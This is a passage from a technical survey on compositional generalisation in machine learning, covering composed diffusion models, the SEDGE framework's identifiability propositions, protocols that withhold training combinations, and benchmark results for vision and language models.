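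In an example with coloured objects from Bradley and colleagues, the second theorem implies that the formula is right for every pair of colours. In practice, yellow combined with blue, cyan and magenta but not with brown, grey, green or red, and more elaborate samplers failed on the same pairs. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) proposes a correction that tracks many candidate pictures throughout sampling and favours those with a high density under both models.

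The error can also be explained by dependence between the conditions. *CFGComposer* (2026), on generating human motion from sound and text, splits the exact score for two conditions into the usual sum and an interaction score, which is zero only if the conditions are independent given the noisy data. In a clear picture, the bird's shape shows whether it is a waterbird, whatever the background. But if noise blurs the bird, a water background makes a waterbird more likely when the two usually go together in training.

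Missing combinations strengthen such links between attributes. *CoInD* (2025) compares diffusion models trained on every combination of attributes with models trained on only some. The models trained on only some performed poorly on unseen combinations, and their attributes were more dependent on each other given the picture. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* reports the same pattern. The recipe therefore tends to be least accurate on datasets with missing combinations, which are the ones where an engineer most needs it. Both papers add a term to the training loss that penalises dependence between attributes given the picture.

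### One model with several conditions

Most users of image generators give one model a single prompt and never add scores themselves. This takes less computation, but it often fails on unseen combinations, according to *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem* (2026). A follow-up paper, *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025), is about when it works. Bradley trained models on CLEVR scenes with a few objects and asked them to generate scenes with more. The table shows the number of objects up to which a model at least sometimes put all of them in the right places.

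| What the model receives | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| A grid marking one object at random | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A list of every object's coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A grid marking one object, with a local architecture | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The models in the first three rows had the same architecture and training pictures, so how an engineer describes a scene to a model can determine whether it extrapolates. The successful model had *local conditional scores*, meaning that the score at a pixel depended on a few nearby pixels and on the conditions relevant there. Bradley proves that scores have a certain form of this locality exactly when the distribution divides into independent blocks, one for each condition. In the last row, she built locality into the network of a model that had failed, and it then succeeded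 with the same training data. This is better evidence that locality enables extrapolation than a correlation between the two would be.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Bradley asked SDXL for a dog, a horse and a cat, in that order from left to right, and it rarely placed all three correctly. Removing a word from the prompt changed the score by about the same amount in different parts of the picture, so the influence of "dog" was not confined to the left. In the network's internal features, concepts from the same category, such as two animals, were 1.4 to 1.6 times as similar as concepts from different categories, such as an animal and an art style. The ratio for the raw pixels was 1.42, so the internal features separate the concepts only slightly better. Bradley describes these findings as suggestive.

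### Features that cause specifications

Zhang and colleagues object to the way most generators represent a request. In the usual diagram, arrows run from the specifications "peacock" and "eating ice cream" to the features of the picture. Some features, such as the beak, depend on both. If the pair never occurs in training, the distribution of those features is undefined unless the engineer assumes a form for the function from specifications to features.

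Their framework, SEDGE, reverses the arrows, so the features determine whether "peacock" is true and, separately, whether "eating ice cream" is true. Given the features, the two specifications are independent, so someone who can already see everything in the picture learns nothing more about whether the bird is eating ice cream from being told that it is a peacock. Each specification then has its own rule, and both rules still apply when the specifications appear together for the first time. As before, the selection variable depends only on the specifications.

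Proposition 1 covers specifications that share no features. Suppose a factory has only sold round watches with metal straps and square watches with leather straps, and a designer wants a round watch with a leather strap. If the design of the dial and the design of the strap are independent in the world at large, then

$$p(\text{dial}, \text{strap} \mid \text{round, leather}) = p_{\text{train}}(\text{dial} \mid \text{round}) \; p_{\text{train}}(\text{strap} \mid \text{leather})$$

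The training data determine both factors, so the new distribution is identifiable.

Proposition 2 states that this fails when the specifications share a feature. Let X₂ be the shared feature, with the value 1 if the picture shows a beak. Independence given the features implies

$$p(X_2 \mid \text{both}) \;\propto\; \frac{p(X_2 \mid \text{peacock})\; p(X_2 \mid \text{ice cream})}{p(X_2)}$$

Zhang and colleagues apply the same Bayes formula, but only to the shared feature. Suppose 90% of peacock pictures show a beak, as do 20% of pictures of someone or something eating ice cream. If 30% of all pictures show a beak, the weight for "beak" is 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.6, and the weight for "no beak" is 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.7 = 0.11. A beak should then appear in 84% of pictures of peacocks eating ice cream. If 50% of all pictures show a beak, that figure drops to 69%. The data do not determine this overall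 rate, because it includes the missing pictures and the dataset may contain the other kinds in the wrong proportions. Nor do they determine the 90% and 20%, because those averages should include the missing pictures too.

By Proposition 3, an engineer can still build a valid example. The engineer first chooses a value of the shared feature that occurs with each specification separately, such as a visible beak, then takes the remaining features of the peacock from peacock pictures with a beak and those of the ice cream scene from ice cream pictures with a beak. The result has a positive probability (or density) under the new combination. This is a weak guarantee, since it rules out impossible pictures but allows very unusual ones.

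Under Proposition 4, the engineer can recover the distribution approximately if the missing cases are rare in the world, both overall and among the cases that meet each specification. The training averages are then close to the true ones, so the engineer can use them in the formula. Zhang and colleagues extend these results to more than two specifications. Specifications within a group may share features freely, as long as the training data contain the desired combination within each group.

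### When the missing combination is common

The rarity assumption holds for peacocks eating ice cream, which are missing from photo collections because they hardly ever occur, but not for waterbirds on land if they are missing because the photographers worked from a boat. An invented example shows how large the error can be. A shop has 1,000 products, half of them plastic, and files them by whether they are waterproof and whether they are cheap. Plastic products are waterproof and cheap independently, each with probability 0.9. For other materials, both probabilities are 0.5, again independently. The shop then loses the folder of products that are both waterproof and cheap.

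| Folder | Plastic | Other materials | Share plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof only | 45 | 125 | 26% |
| Cheap only | 45 | 125 | 26% |
| Neither | 5 | 125 | 4% |
| Both (lost) | 405 | 125 | 76% |

In the surviving folders, plastic makes up 26% of the waterproof products, 26% of the cheap ones and 20% of all products. With these figures, the approximation in Proposition 4 estimates that plastic makes up 34% of the lost folder, less than half the true share. The assumption is badly wrong because more than half of all the products are in the lost folder.

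The surviving folders nevertheless determine the answer. For plastic, multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third gives 45 × 45 / 5 = 405. For other materials, it gives 125 × 125 / 125 = 125. Both match the lost folder exactly. The general formula is

$$p(X \mid \text{both}) \;\propto\; \frac{p(X \mid \text{first only})\; p(X \mid \text{second only})}{p(X \mid \text{neither})}$$

This is the rule for additive energies, and it follows from Zhang and colleagues' own assumptions. If the specifications are independent given the features, each cell's distribution is p(X) times one factor for each specification, and the division removes the unwanted factors. Proposition 2 is therefore too broad as stated. It holds when the training data contain only cases that meet exactly one specification. If the data also contain enough cases that meet neither, the new distribution is identifiable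 without any assumption about rarity. The calculation can still be fragile, because in this example it depends on five plastic products.

The two approaches therefore need different data. Additive energies need three of the four cells. With no shared features, Zhang and colleagues' structure needs only two, so in the watch example the data need not include a square watch with a metal strap. But the engineer has to know which features belong to which specification. Every round watch in the data has a metal strap, so the engineer can't tell from the data whether "round" refers to the dial or to the strap. Proposition 4 is less useful with only two cells, because it assumes that very little is missing overall and the "neither" cell would be missing as well.

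### From the propositions to samples

Both of Zhang and colleagues' sampling procedures use networks that predict each specification from its features. The first is an optimisation that starts from a random training example and repeatedly adjusts the features, for instance 1,000 times, to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and requested specifications. It also keeps the range of each individual feature close to its range in training, since the optimiser may otherwise find implausible features for which the networks still predict the requested specifications.

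The second procedure, *diffusion posterior sampling*, uses a diffusion model trained on the features:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove a little of the noise.
3. Predict the specifications from the current features, and move the features in the direction that brings the predictions closer to the request.
4. Add a small amount of new noise, and repeat from step 2 until none is left.

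The diffusion model keeps the features realistic, but it learned what is realistic from data that lack the combination. The optimisation is freer to leave the training distribution, but it has fewer safeguards against producing meaningless output.

In both procedures, the prediction networks also learn from the selected data, which creates a further difficulty. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives a theorem that the true probability of an outcome given some inputs can be recovered from selected data only if the outcome is independent of the selection once the inputs are known. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) applies this condition to samples chosen by their outcome, where it fails. It also fails here, because the outcomes are the specifications and the selection depends on them directly.

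Suppose a picture meets each of two specifications with a probability of 0.9. If the training data exclude everything that meets both, a network that fits these data perfectly will assign each specification a probability of 0.47, for a product of 0.22. A second picture that meets the first specification with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.99 is a better answer to the request, but the network assigns them probabilities of 0.08 and 0.91, for a product of 0.075. A procedure that maximises the product would therefore choose the worse picture.

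Zhang and colleagues reduce the distortion by restricting each network to the features of its own specification. The fitted odds of "peacock" are then too low by a factor that depends only on how often the shared features occur with "eating ice cream". If they do so 5% of the time, the odds are 5% too low. If the specifications share no features, the factor is the same for all pictures, so it doesn't change their order.

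### Tests on synthetic data

Zhang and colleagues' main synthetic test has three features and two numerical specifications:

$$Z_1 = 0.8X_1 + 0.6X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad Z_2 = 0.6X_3 + 0.8X_2 + \text{noise}$$

They removed every case with Z₁ below 0.8 and Z₂ above 1.0 from the training data, then tried to generate such cases. They measured the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the generated features and the true ones, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Their method had a lower MMD than models that ignored the structure or generated the features from the specifications. They then generated data that broke their assumptions.

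| How the data were generated | MMD, optimisation | MMD, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| As the framework assumes | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Specifications cause features, none shared | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Specifications cause features, some shared | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| One specification influences the other | 0.103 | 0.097 |
| All specifications linked | 0.060 | 0.074 |

The error grows when features are shared under the reversed arrows, as the theory predicts, and it grows most when one specification influences the other. Oddly, linking all the specifications raises the error less than a single link does. Zhang and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, though the error more than doubles in the worst case. When they removed independence from their method, the MMD rose from 0.047 to 0.069. Removing the sparsity penalty, which limits each specification to a few features, made almost no difference.

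In the main test, the shared feature, X₂, only varies between 0.75 and 0.8, so it can change Z₁ by no more than 0.03, while X₁ can change it by 0.8. This makes the task close to the identifiable case in Proposition 1, and so easier than it looks. That may be why the method does well even though, by the formulas above, the missing cases make up about 16% of the population and more than half of all cases with Z₁ below 0.8.

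A separate experiment varied how badly the rarity assumption fails. From the mildest to the most severe setting, the diffusion procedure's MMD rose from 0.043 to 0.067, while the optimisation's MMD fell from 0.055 to 0.043. The standard deviations were about 0.01 to 0.03, so these results don't show a clear trend.

### The peacock test

For pictures, Zhang and colleagues used SANA, an image generator, and Aligner, which represents pictures and prompts as lists of concepts. They treated Aligner's image concepts as the features and its text concepts as the specifications, and trained a network to predict each text concept from a few image concepts. Diffusion posterior sampling then produced new image concepts, which SANA turned into a picture.

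In the examples Zhang and colleagues show, other generators drew a peacock touching the ice cream without eating it, or added whole birds to a suitcase that should only have had wings. SEDGE followed these prompts more closely. When they removed its sparsity penalty and independence structure, it also drew a full bird instead of a wing. They judge SEDGE comparable to GPT5.2 and better than QwenImage, which has about twelve times as many parameters, but this comparison is based on selected pictures.

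The only numerical comparison uses 75 prompts, with GPT-4o scoring how well each picture matches its prompt.

| Generator | Average match with the prompt |
|---|---|
| SANA | 51.9% |
| Aligner | 50.0% |
| SEDGE | 53.0% |

SEDGE's lead over SANA is 1.1 points, less than a single prompt is worth. Zhang and colleagues report no margin of error. If GPT-4o had marked each picture pass or fail, the standard error of each score would be nearly six points. Comparing the generators on the same prompts would reduce the uncertainty in the difference, but probably not by enough to make this result convincing.

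It is also uncertain whether the combinations were new to the system. Zhang and colleagues compared the test prompts with the training prompts and found no complete combination in common. They don't say whether this check covered the pictures SANA's developers originally trained it on. Those pictures could have included a photograph or cartoon of a bird eating ice cream, perhaps with a caption that didn't mention the combination. SANA's own score suggests it could already handle many of these requests about as well as SEDGE.

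### How image generators handle unusual requests

Independent tests confirm that current image generators have trouble with unusual combinations. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests generators on 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, each matched with a common pair. A vision-language model checks whether both concepts appear in the picture and stand in the right relation. The generators did well on the common pairs and consistently worse on the rare ones.

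The errors usually make the object look too ordinary. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the examples "a yawning orange" and "a shrimp made of steel", for which the pictures stayed close to ordinary oranges and shrimps. *RADIANCE* (2026) attributes this to the strong association between an object and its usual appearance. A model asked for a dolphin with thorns was trained on many pictures of smooth dolphins, so each denoising step tends to move the picture towards a smooth dolphin, even if the model can draw thorns on other things.

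These tests use rare combinations, which may still occur somewhere among a generator's training pictures. Some of the failures may therefore belong with case A, where more examples or larger weights could help. To study case B, researchers have to control the training data. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) does this with coloured digits, training a generator on 120 of the 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour and holding out the other 40. Bradley examined a generator trained on a known collection of Flickr photographs. It could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination she reports was definitely absent from its training set.

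## Testing whether a system extrapolates

Testing whether a system handles new combinations requires leaving some combinations out of training. An ordinary test set contains new examples of combinations the system trained on, and a standard benchmark for distribution shift has the same limitation if every group occurs in training. For example, group DRO is among the better methods on the full Waterbirds data, but it does no better than ordinary training when one group is removed from the training set.

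### Withholding whole combinations

A fair test has six steps:

1. List the specifications and count the training examples of each combination.
2. Choose some combinations to withhold. Remove every example of them from the training data, the validation data and anything else that influences the choice of model or settings.
3. Check that each single value still occurs in training. If the method assumes additivity, also check that the withheld combinations lie in the discrete affine hull of the rest.
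4. Train the system, then test it on the withheld combinations and, separately, on new examples of the seen ones.
5. Put the withheld combinations back, withhold others and repeat. Report the result of every split, including the worst.
6. Run a simple additive rule on the same splits.

The additive rule in step 6 shows what score a system can reach without learning any interactions. For gene pairs, the rule beat seven deep-learning models.

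A large number of test images doesn't necessarily show how many combinations a system can handle. Ten thousand pictures of waterbirds on land give a precise score for that combination only. Suppose a system fails on a tenth of all unseen combinations. If an engineer withholds five at random, the chance of missing every failure is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The engineer would have to withhold 29 to bring that chance below 5%.

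A test can be too easy if the same object appears in both the training and test pictures. If one cut-out pelican is pasted onto water in a training picture and onto land in a test picture, the network may recognise that pelican rather than waterbirds in general. All pictures of one bird should therefore go into the same set, either training or test.

Validation data can leak information too, if it includes the test combinations. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, a paper from IBM and ETH Zurich, gives an idea of the size of this effect. For each network, it compares the test score of the version that did best on ordinary validation data with the highest test score reached at any point in training. The second was 9.3 percentage points higher on average. An engineer who used the test combinations to decide when to stop training would report the higher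 score, but could not reproduce it for combinations that have no data.

Withholding further combinations for validation only is legitimate, but in the same comparison it worked slightly worse than ordinary validation data, leaving a gap of 10.0 points. The researchers used only one validation combination, which may have been too easy. In one experiment on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, a ResNet-18 network scored 100% on its validation combination and 21% on the test combinations.

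### New combinations and new hospitals

Withholding combinations leaves everything else unchanged. The test pictures come from the same cameras and the same places as the training pictures, so a good score says little about a new hospital or a new camera. Suppose a tumour detector will meet both a new hospital and a new combination of tumour type and tissue. An engineer with data from three hospitals can train on the seen combinations from hospitals A and B and run four tests:

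| | Hospitals A and B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|
| Seen combinations | Ordinary test | Effect of a new hospital |
| Withheld combinations | Effect of a new combination | Effect of both together |

The fourth test is necessary because the two effects may not be additive. A detector might work with hospital C's scanner on familiar tumours but still fail when an unfamiliar combination gives it less information to use.

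### Five thousand vision models

Withheld combinations can differ from the training data a little or a lot. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* measures this with a *compositional similarity index*, c. The researchers first reserve some values of each attribute. A training picture may contain at most c reserved values, and every picture with more goes into the test set. If the reserved values are "small", "cube" and "blue", the index has these meanings:

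| c | Reserved values in the training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | At least one value never seen |
| 1 | One at a time | Two or three reserved values together |
| 2 | Up to two together | Small blue cubes |
| 3 | Any number | New pictures of seen combinations |

With c = 1, the training data have the one-factor-at-a-time design, so a method whose additive assumption held would have enough data to succeed.

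The researchers trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets, most of them computer-drawn and one made of photographs of objects held by a robot. At every value of c, about 60% of the pictures were for training and 40% for testing, so a change in the score doesn't come from a change in the amount of data. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every attribute right. These are the results of an ordinary ResNet-18 on four of the datasets:

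| Test accuracy | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0% | 21.4% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR | 0% | 24.7% | 45.5% | 71.7% |
| MPI3D (photographs) | 0% | 41.6% | 55.6% | 95.0% |
| Shapes3D | 0% | 85.5% | 100% | 100% |

The same network on the same dataset can score 21% or 98%, depending on which combinations the engineer withholds. A claim that a model "generalises compositionally" means little without this information. The zeros in the first column are unsurprising, because training pushes the probability of an unseen value towards zero, just as it does for an unseen group. Accuracy does not always rise with c. On MPI3D it fell to 65.5% at c = 4, perhaps because the researchers had to reserve different values at each level to keep the training share at 60%.

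The position of the withheld region also affects how hard the test is. The study withheld values at the end of each range, such as the largest sizes, and notes that a gap in the middle would be easier for a model that can interpolate.

This protocol needs one training run per model, whereas testing each pair of attributes separately would take 15 runs for six attributes. Pairwise tests gave scores 11.6 points higher on average, which the researchers partly attribute to withholding only 10% of the data instead of 40%. However, pairwise tests show which attributes cause the failures, and this protocol does not. It also withholds only one set of combinations for each dataset and level, repeated with three random seeds, so it doesn't measure how much the score depends on which combinations are withheld.

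### What a better architecture costs

At c = 1, the most successful design used a separate network for each attribute. The paper also proposes *Attribute Invariant Networks* (AINs), in which each attribute has its own first layer and its own output but shares everything in between, so an error in the predicted colour never changes the first layer for shape.

| Test accuracy, c = 1 | ResNet-18 | AIN | Separate networks |
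|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Extra parameters | None | 6.4% to 16% | 300% to 600% |

On the remaining two datasets, Shapes3D and dSprites, separate networks scored 96.1% and 61.3%. Across all six datasets, AINs scored 23.4 points higher on average than an ordinary ResNet-18. They save memory more than computation, since the shared layers still process the image once for each attribute. The researchers stress that neither design guarantees that the network keeps the attributes apart. The 61.3% on dSprites supports this, since the separate networks scored between 95% and 100% on new examples of seen combinations.

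Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not improve results in the pairwise tests, and starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs usually made results worse. On CLEVR, for example, a pretrained ResNet-101 scored 15.2% at c = 1, compared with 36.0% for one trained from scratch. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found that pretraining helped its models, so an engineer should test a pretrained network on the task at hand rather than rely on either result.

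### A perfect score from a built-in bias

A network that passes such a test may still not have learned parts it can reuse elsewhere. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) argue this in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, using puzzles modelled on ARC, a set of visual reasoning tasks in which the solver turns one coloured grid into another. Each input is a grid with one coloured object and an instruction, and the network has to draw the resulting grid. The instruction in one task is to move the object five pixels in one of two directions, and in the other it is to rotate the object by 90 or 180 degrees.

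Shape, colour and instruction have two values each, which makes eight combinations. The training set contains a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one value, which is the same one-factor-at-a-time design as c = 1. Three of the remaining four combinations are at *distance 1*, meaning they differ from the nearest training combination in one value. The last is at *distance 2*.

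Dimitriadis and Samothrakis tested three common types of network and two of their own design. Their own two determine where to copy each pixel of the input, and one of them is biased towards moving whole rows and columns together. A picture counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

| Correct pictures, moving task | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network (MLP) and convolutional network | At most 10% | 0% |
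| Transformer | 40% | 0% |
| Copying network with a bias towards whole rows and columns | 100% | 100% |

No network generalised in the rotation task, where moving whole rows doesn't help, not even the last one, which had a perfect score in the moving task. The two copying networks solved part of the distance 1 test, and the others did worse than in the moving task. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that the perfect score came from the bias they had built in. They also displayed the network's final layer, which is possible because the layer records where each pixel goes, and judged its features too complicated to be useful for composition.

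The failure on rotation doesn't prove that the network lacks separate, reusable features for shape, colour and movement, since a network could have these and still be unable to rotate anything. For an engineer whose robot only ever moves objects in straight lines, the first score is the relevant one, and a suitable built-in bias is an advantage. The objection does apply to the broader claim that a network has learned to compose in general. Anyone making that claim should also test the network on a task that its built-in bias doesn't suit, and check whether another system can reuse the network's features.

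### When a new combination contains a new part

*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, December 2024) suggests why some withheld combinations are harder than others. The study tested Slot Attention, a network that divides a picture into objects, represents each one separately and then redraws the picture. It compared this network with a Wasserstein auto-encoder (WAE), which compresses the whole picture at once.

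In the first test, Montero and colleagues removed half the colours of one shape from the training data, and Slot Attention redrew the missing combinations well. In the second, they removed half the rotations of a heart. The network seemed to identify both the shape and the rotation, but it drew the heart badly. The researchers suspected the notch at the top of the heart was the problem, because in an unfamiliar rotation it is a small pattern of pixels that no training picture contains.

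They checked this with the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five squares. All twelve have only straight edges and right angles, so when the training data lacks one shape at some rotation, the other shapes still supply the same edges and corners. After training without half the rotations of four of the shapes, a simplified version of the network successfully redrew the missing combinations.

| Error in the redrawn picture | Seen combinations | Withheld combinations |
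|---|---|---|
| New colours, Slot Attention | 1.63 | 9.76 |
| New colours, WAE | 18.66 | 180.34 |
| New rotations of the heart, Slot Attention | 1.50 | 3.06 |
| New rotations of the heart, WAE | 7.10 | 14.20 |
| New rotations of pentominoes, simplified network | 1.11 | 2.15 |
| New rotations of pentominoes, WAE | 5.30 | 10.55 |

The explanation is plausible, but these numbers give it little support. The error about doubled both for the heart, which Montero and colleagues count as a failure, and for the pentominoes, which they count as a success. The difference is visible only in the pictures. A badly drawn notch barely changes an error averaged over all pixels, so an engineer testing a generator should look at its output as well as its score. Montero and colleagues also ran each test with a single random seed, after finding little variation in preliminary runs.

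If the explanation is right, counting combinations of shape and rotation is not enough. That count puts both the heart and the pentominoes in case B, where each individual value has been seen. Only a list that includes the small parts of each shape would show that the heart contains something new.

The network's correct pictures did not show that it had formed a reusable representation of shape. When Montero and colleagues trained a classifier to read the shape from the network's internal representation, it was right for 97.7% of the seen combinations and 49.9% of the withheld ones. This directly supports the distinction Dimitriadis and Samothrakis draw between correct output and reusable features.

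Researchers have since moved from testing whether networks can redraw pictures to testing whether they can name the pictures' attributes. Vision networks may struggle with new combinations of shape and size because these also contain unfamiliar features. In the dSprites dataset, for example, a heart of a new size has curves that no other shape supplies. But the experiments by the IBM and ETH Zurich researchers don't separate this explanation from other possible causes.

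### When nobody knows what the model has read

The hard part of testing language models is showing that a combination is new. A model may have been trained on much of the public internet, and outsiders usually can't search its training data. Even those who can would miss paraphrases and translations if they searched for the exact words. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* notes that even defining "out of distribution" isn't straightforward for complex real-world data.

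That paper instead uses formal languages, in which a few explicit rules define which strings are allowed. Suppose every training string follows two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first. A prompt that begins with b breaks the second rule, so it can't have occurred in training. The experimenter can then check whether the model still completes the string with equal numbers of a's and b's.

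Tests on pretrained models can't offer the same certainty. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) *fine-tuned* (trained further) two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to translate instructions or questions into formal code, for instance "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of three actions. Every word and rule in the test set also occurs in the fine-tuning data, but none of the types of combination do. These conditions apply only to the fine-tuning data. The four benchmarks had been public for years before the models came out, so the models' earlier training data may have included some of the test answers.

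Fu and Liu compared two ways of fine-tuning a model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the correct answer word by word. In their version of *reinforcement learning*, the model writes eight answers to each question and learns to favour those with higher rewards. They applied it after a round of supervised fine-tuning. The table gives results for the simplest reward, 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise.

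| Fully correct answers | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, longer sequences | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
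| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but by only 1 to 7 points. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right parts and the right structure, made little difference except on longer SCAN sequences, where Llama's accuracy reached 23.4%. Both models usually failed even at this simple kind of extrapolation, to longer sequences of familiar commands.

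The comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores, because any leaked answers were available to both, but leakage could still distort it. Fu and Liu found that reinforcement learning mainly improved the model's first answer. When they allowed many attempts per question, the two methods did about equally well. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, rather than enable it to find new ones, and some of those answers could be memorised.

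### Two facts that never met in training

If a model is trained from scratch on invented facts, we know exactly what it has read. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) uses this method to study questions that require two steps. For example, given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should be able to work out when Barack's wife was born without first writing down that she is Michelle. The paper's own facts are made of meaningless symbols, with 20 facts about each of 200 entities, or 4,000 in all.

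One experiment randomly split a set of facts into groups of 95% and 5%. It trained an eight-layer model similar to GPT-2 on every fact individually, but on two-step questions only about the 95%. The model learned to answer new two-step questions about the 95%, but its accuracy on two-step questions about the 5% stayed near zero. It had learned the facts in the smaller group and how to combine facts in the larger one, but it could not combine those in the smaller group.

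Earlier studies had traced the difficulty to the second step. The lower layers of such a model look up the first fact, and the upper layers use the result to look up the second. A fact that appears only on its own in the training data may be available only in the lower layers, where the second step can't use it. Venuto and Venuto therefore added a second copy of every fact to the training data, with a filler symbol that moved it to the position it would have in the second step. They added no two-step questions. After long training, the model answered all the test questions about the 5% correctly.

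They then removed parts of this change to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the training data | Two-step questions about the 5% |
|---|---|
| None | Near zero |
| All facts also in the second-step position | Fully solved |
| Only the 5% in that position | Not solved |
| All of the 95% but only some of the 5% in that position | Partly solved |
| All facts in that position, but no two-step questions | Not solved, and neither were those about the 95% |

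The new format helps only if both kinds of fact use it. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the 95% link the format to the two-step questions, and the format then links those questions to the 5%.

The fix works partly by making the test less novel. In the original data, the model had seen every fact, and had seen other facts in the second-step position, but had never seen the 5% there. The new format supplies most of that missing combination. This is useful for anyone who controls the training data, but it does not make a model better at handling combinations that are still missing. The study also covers only two steps and artificial facts. In a larger version of the experiment, showing only some of the 5% in the new position did not help at all.

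Controlling what a model is trained on does not show how it reaches its answers. Venuto and Venuto describe a 2026 method by Lin and colleagues that enables a model to answer two-step questions without any two-step training. Lin and colleagues say the model learns a direct link from the first entity to the final answer rather than reasoning in two steps. When Venuto and Venuto tried the method on their more complex data, it did not generalise.

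### Longer tasks and the newest models

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that current language models remain unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, despite superhuman results on some tasks. They tested whether a *harness*, a program that decides what the model sees at each step and which tools it can use, can help.

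Most harnesses give the model the whole history of its work at every step, so a longer task produces a longer and less familiar input. In a *Recursive Language Model* (RLM), the harness stores the material outside the model. The model writes short programs that split that material into pieces, send each piece to a fresh copy of a language model and combine the answers. Each call still receives a familiar kind of input, even if the task is far longer than any in training.

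Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with and without harnesses, on short versions of six tasks. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training texts had up to 64,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) and two hidden items to find. The test texts had up to 4 million tokens and eight items. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones. With the RLM harness, scores on the long tasks rose along with those on the short ones.

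Other tests measured transfer between subjects. For example, a model that had learned to sort short questions by type then had to classify messages as spam or not spam. The RLM again generalised best, provided the new task could be divided up in the same way as the old one. Harnesses that could run programs but not call further models did worse on tasks that needed judgement about many small pieces of text.

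This result is about the whole system rather than the network inside it. The network has to extrapolate less because the harness divides up the task, as the planner in *SpecMAGIC* does. The approach depends on the task having such parts and on the model handling each one reliably. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab confirmed, for one task whose subtasks have known answers, that the model was about as accurate on the subtasks in the long tests as in training. However, they use "in-distribution" loosely to mean any input a model can respond to sensibly, whether or not it resembles anything in the training data.

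Their charts include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, run in the same harness as a reference. They did not train this model, and outsiders can't check which of these tasks or combinations it had already seen. Its scores measure how well it does the tasks, but not how much of that performance is extrapolation. To measure extrapolation in a finished model, a tester would have to invent the rules and facts after the model's training ended and keep them private until the test.

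## When no assumption can be defended

Sometimes the target lies outside the training support and nobody can justify a rule for how its parts combine. More data from the same source won't show which rule is right, because the candidate rules all fit those data. An engineer can still collect data for some of the missing combinations, accept a range of answers, or let the system abstain.

### Choosing which combinations to collect

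A few photographs of waterbirds on land would turn case B into case A. But with many attributes, too many combinations are missing to collect them all. Statisticians have long planned experiments with *fractional factorial designs*, which test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations.

Suppose the farmer can try only four of the eight combinations of fertiliser, irrigation and pesticide. One design uses the four combinations with an odd number of treatments. Suppose also that untreated land yields 4 tonnes, fertiliser adds 2, and irrigation and pesticide add 1 each.

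| Trial | Yield if effects add | Yield if irrigation and pesticide together add 2 more |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser only | 6 | 6 |
| Irrigation only | 5 | 5 |
| Pesticide only | 5 | 5 |
| All three | 8 | 10 |
| Estimated effect of fertiliser | 2 | 3 |

To estimate the effect of fertiliser, the farmer takes the average yield of the two trials with it and subtracts the average of the two without it. Irrigation and pesticide each occur in one trial of each pair, so their separate effects cancel. But they occur together in only one trial, which also has fertiliser, so in the last column the estimate for fertiliser includes half of their interaction. An additive rule fits all four yields perfectly in both columns, so the farmer can't tell from these data that the estimate from the last column is wrong.

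In return, the farmer gets more precise predictions. Testing each treatment alone plus an untreated plot also takes four trials, but if effects add, the resulting prediction for all three treatments together has seven times the variance of a single trial. With the fractional design, the prediction for each missing combination has the same variance as a single trial. The predicted yield for untreated land is half the sum of the three single-treatment yields minus half the yield with all three, or 8 − 4 = 4.

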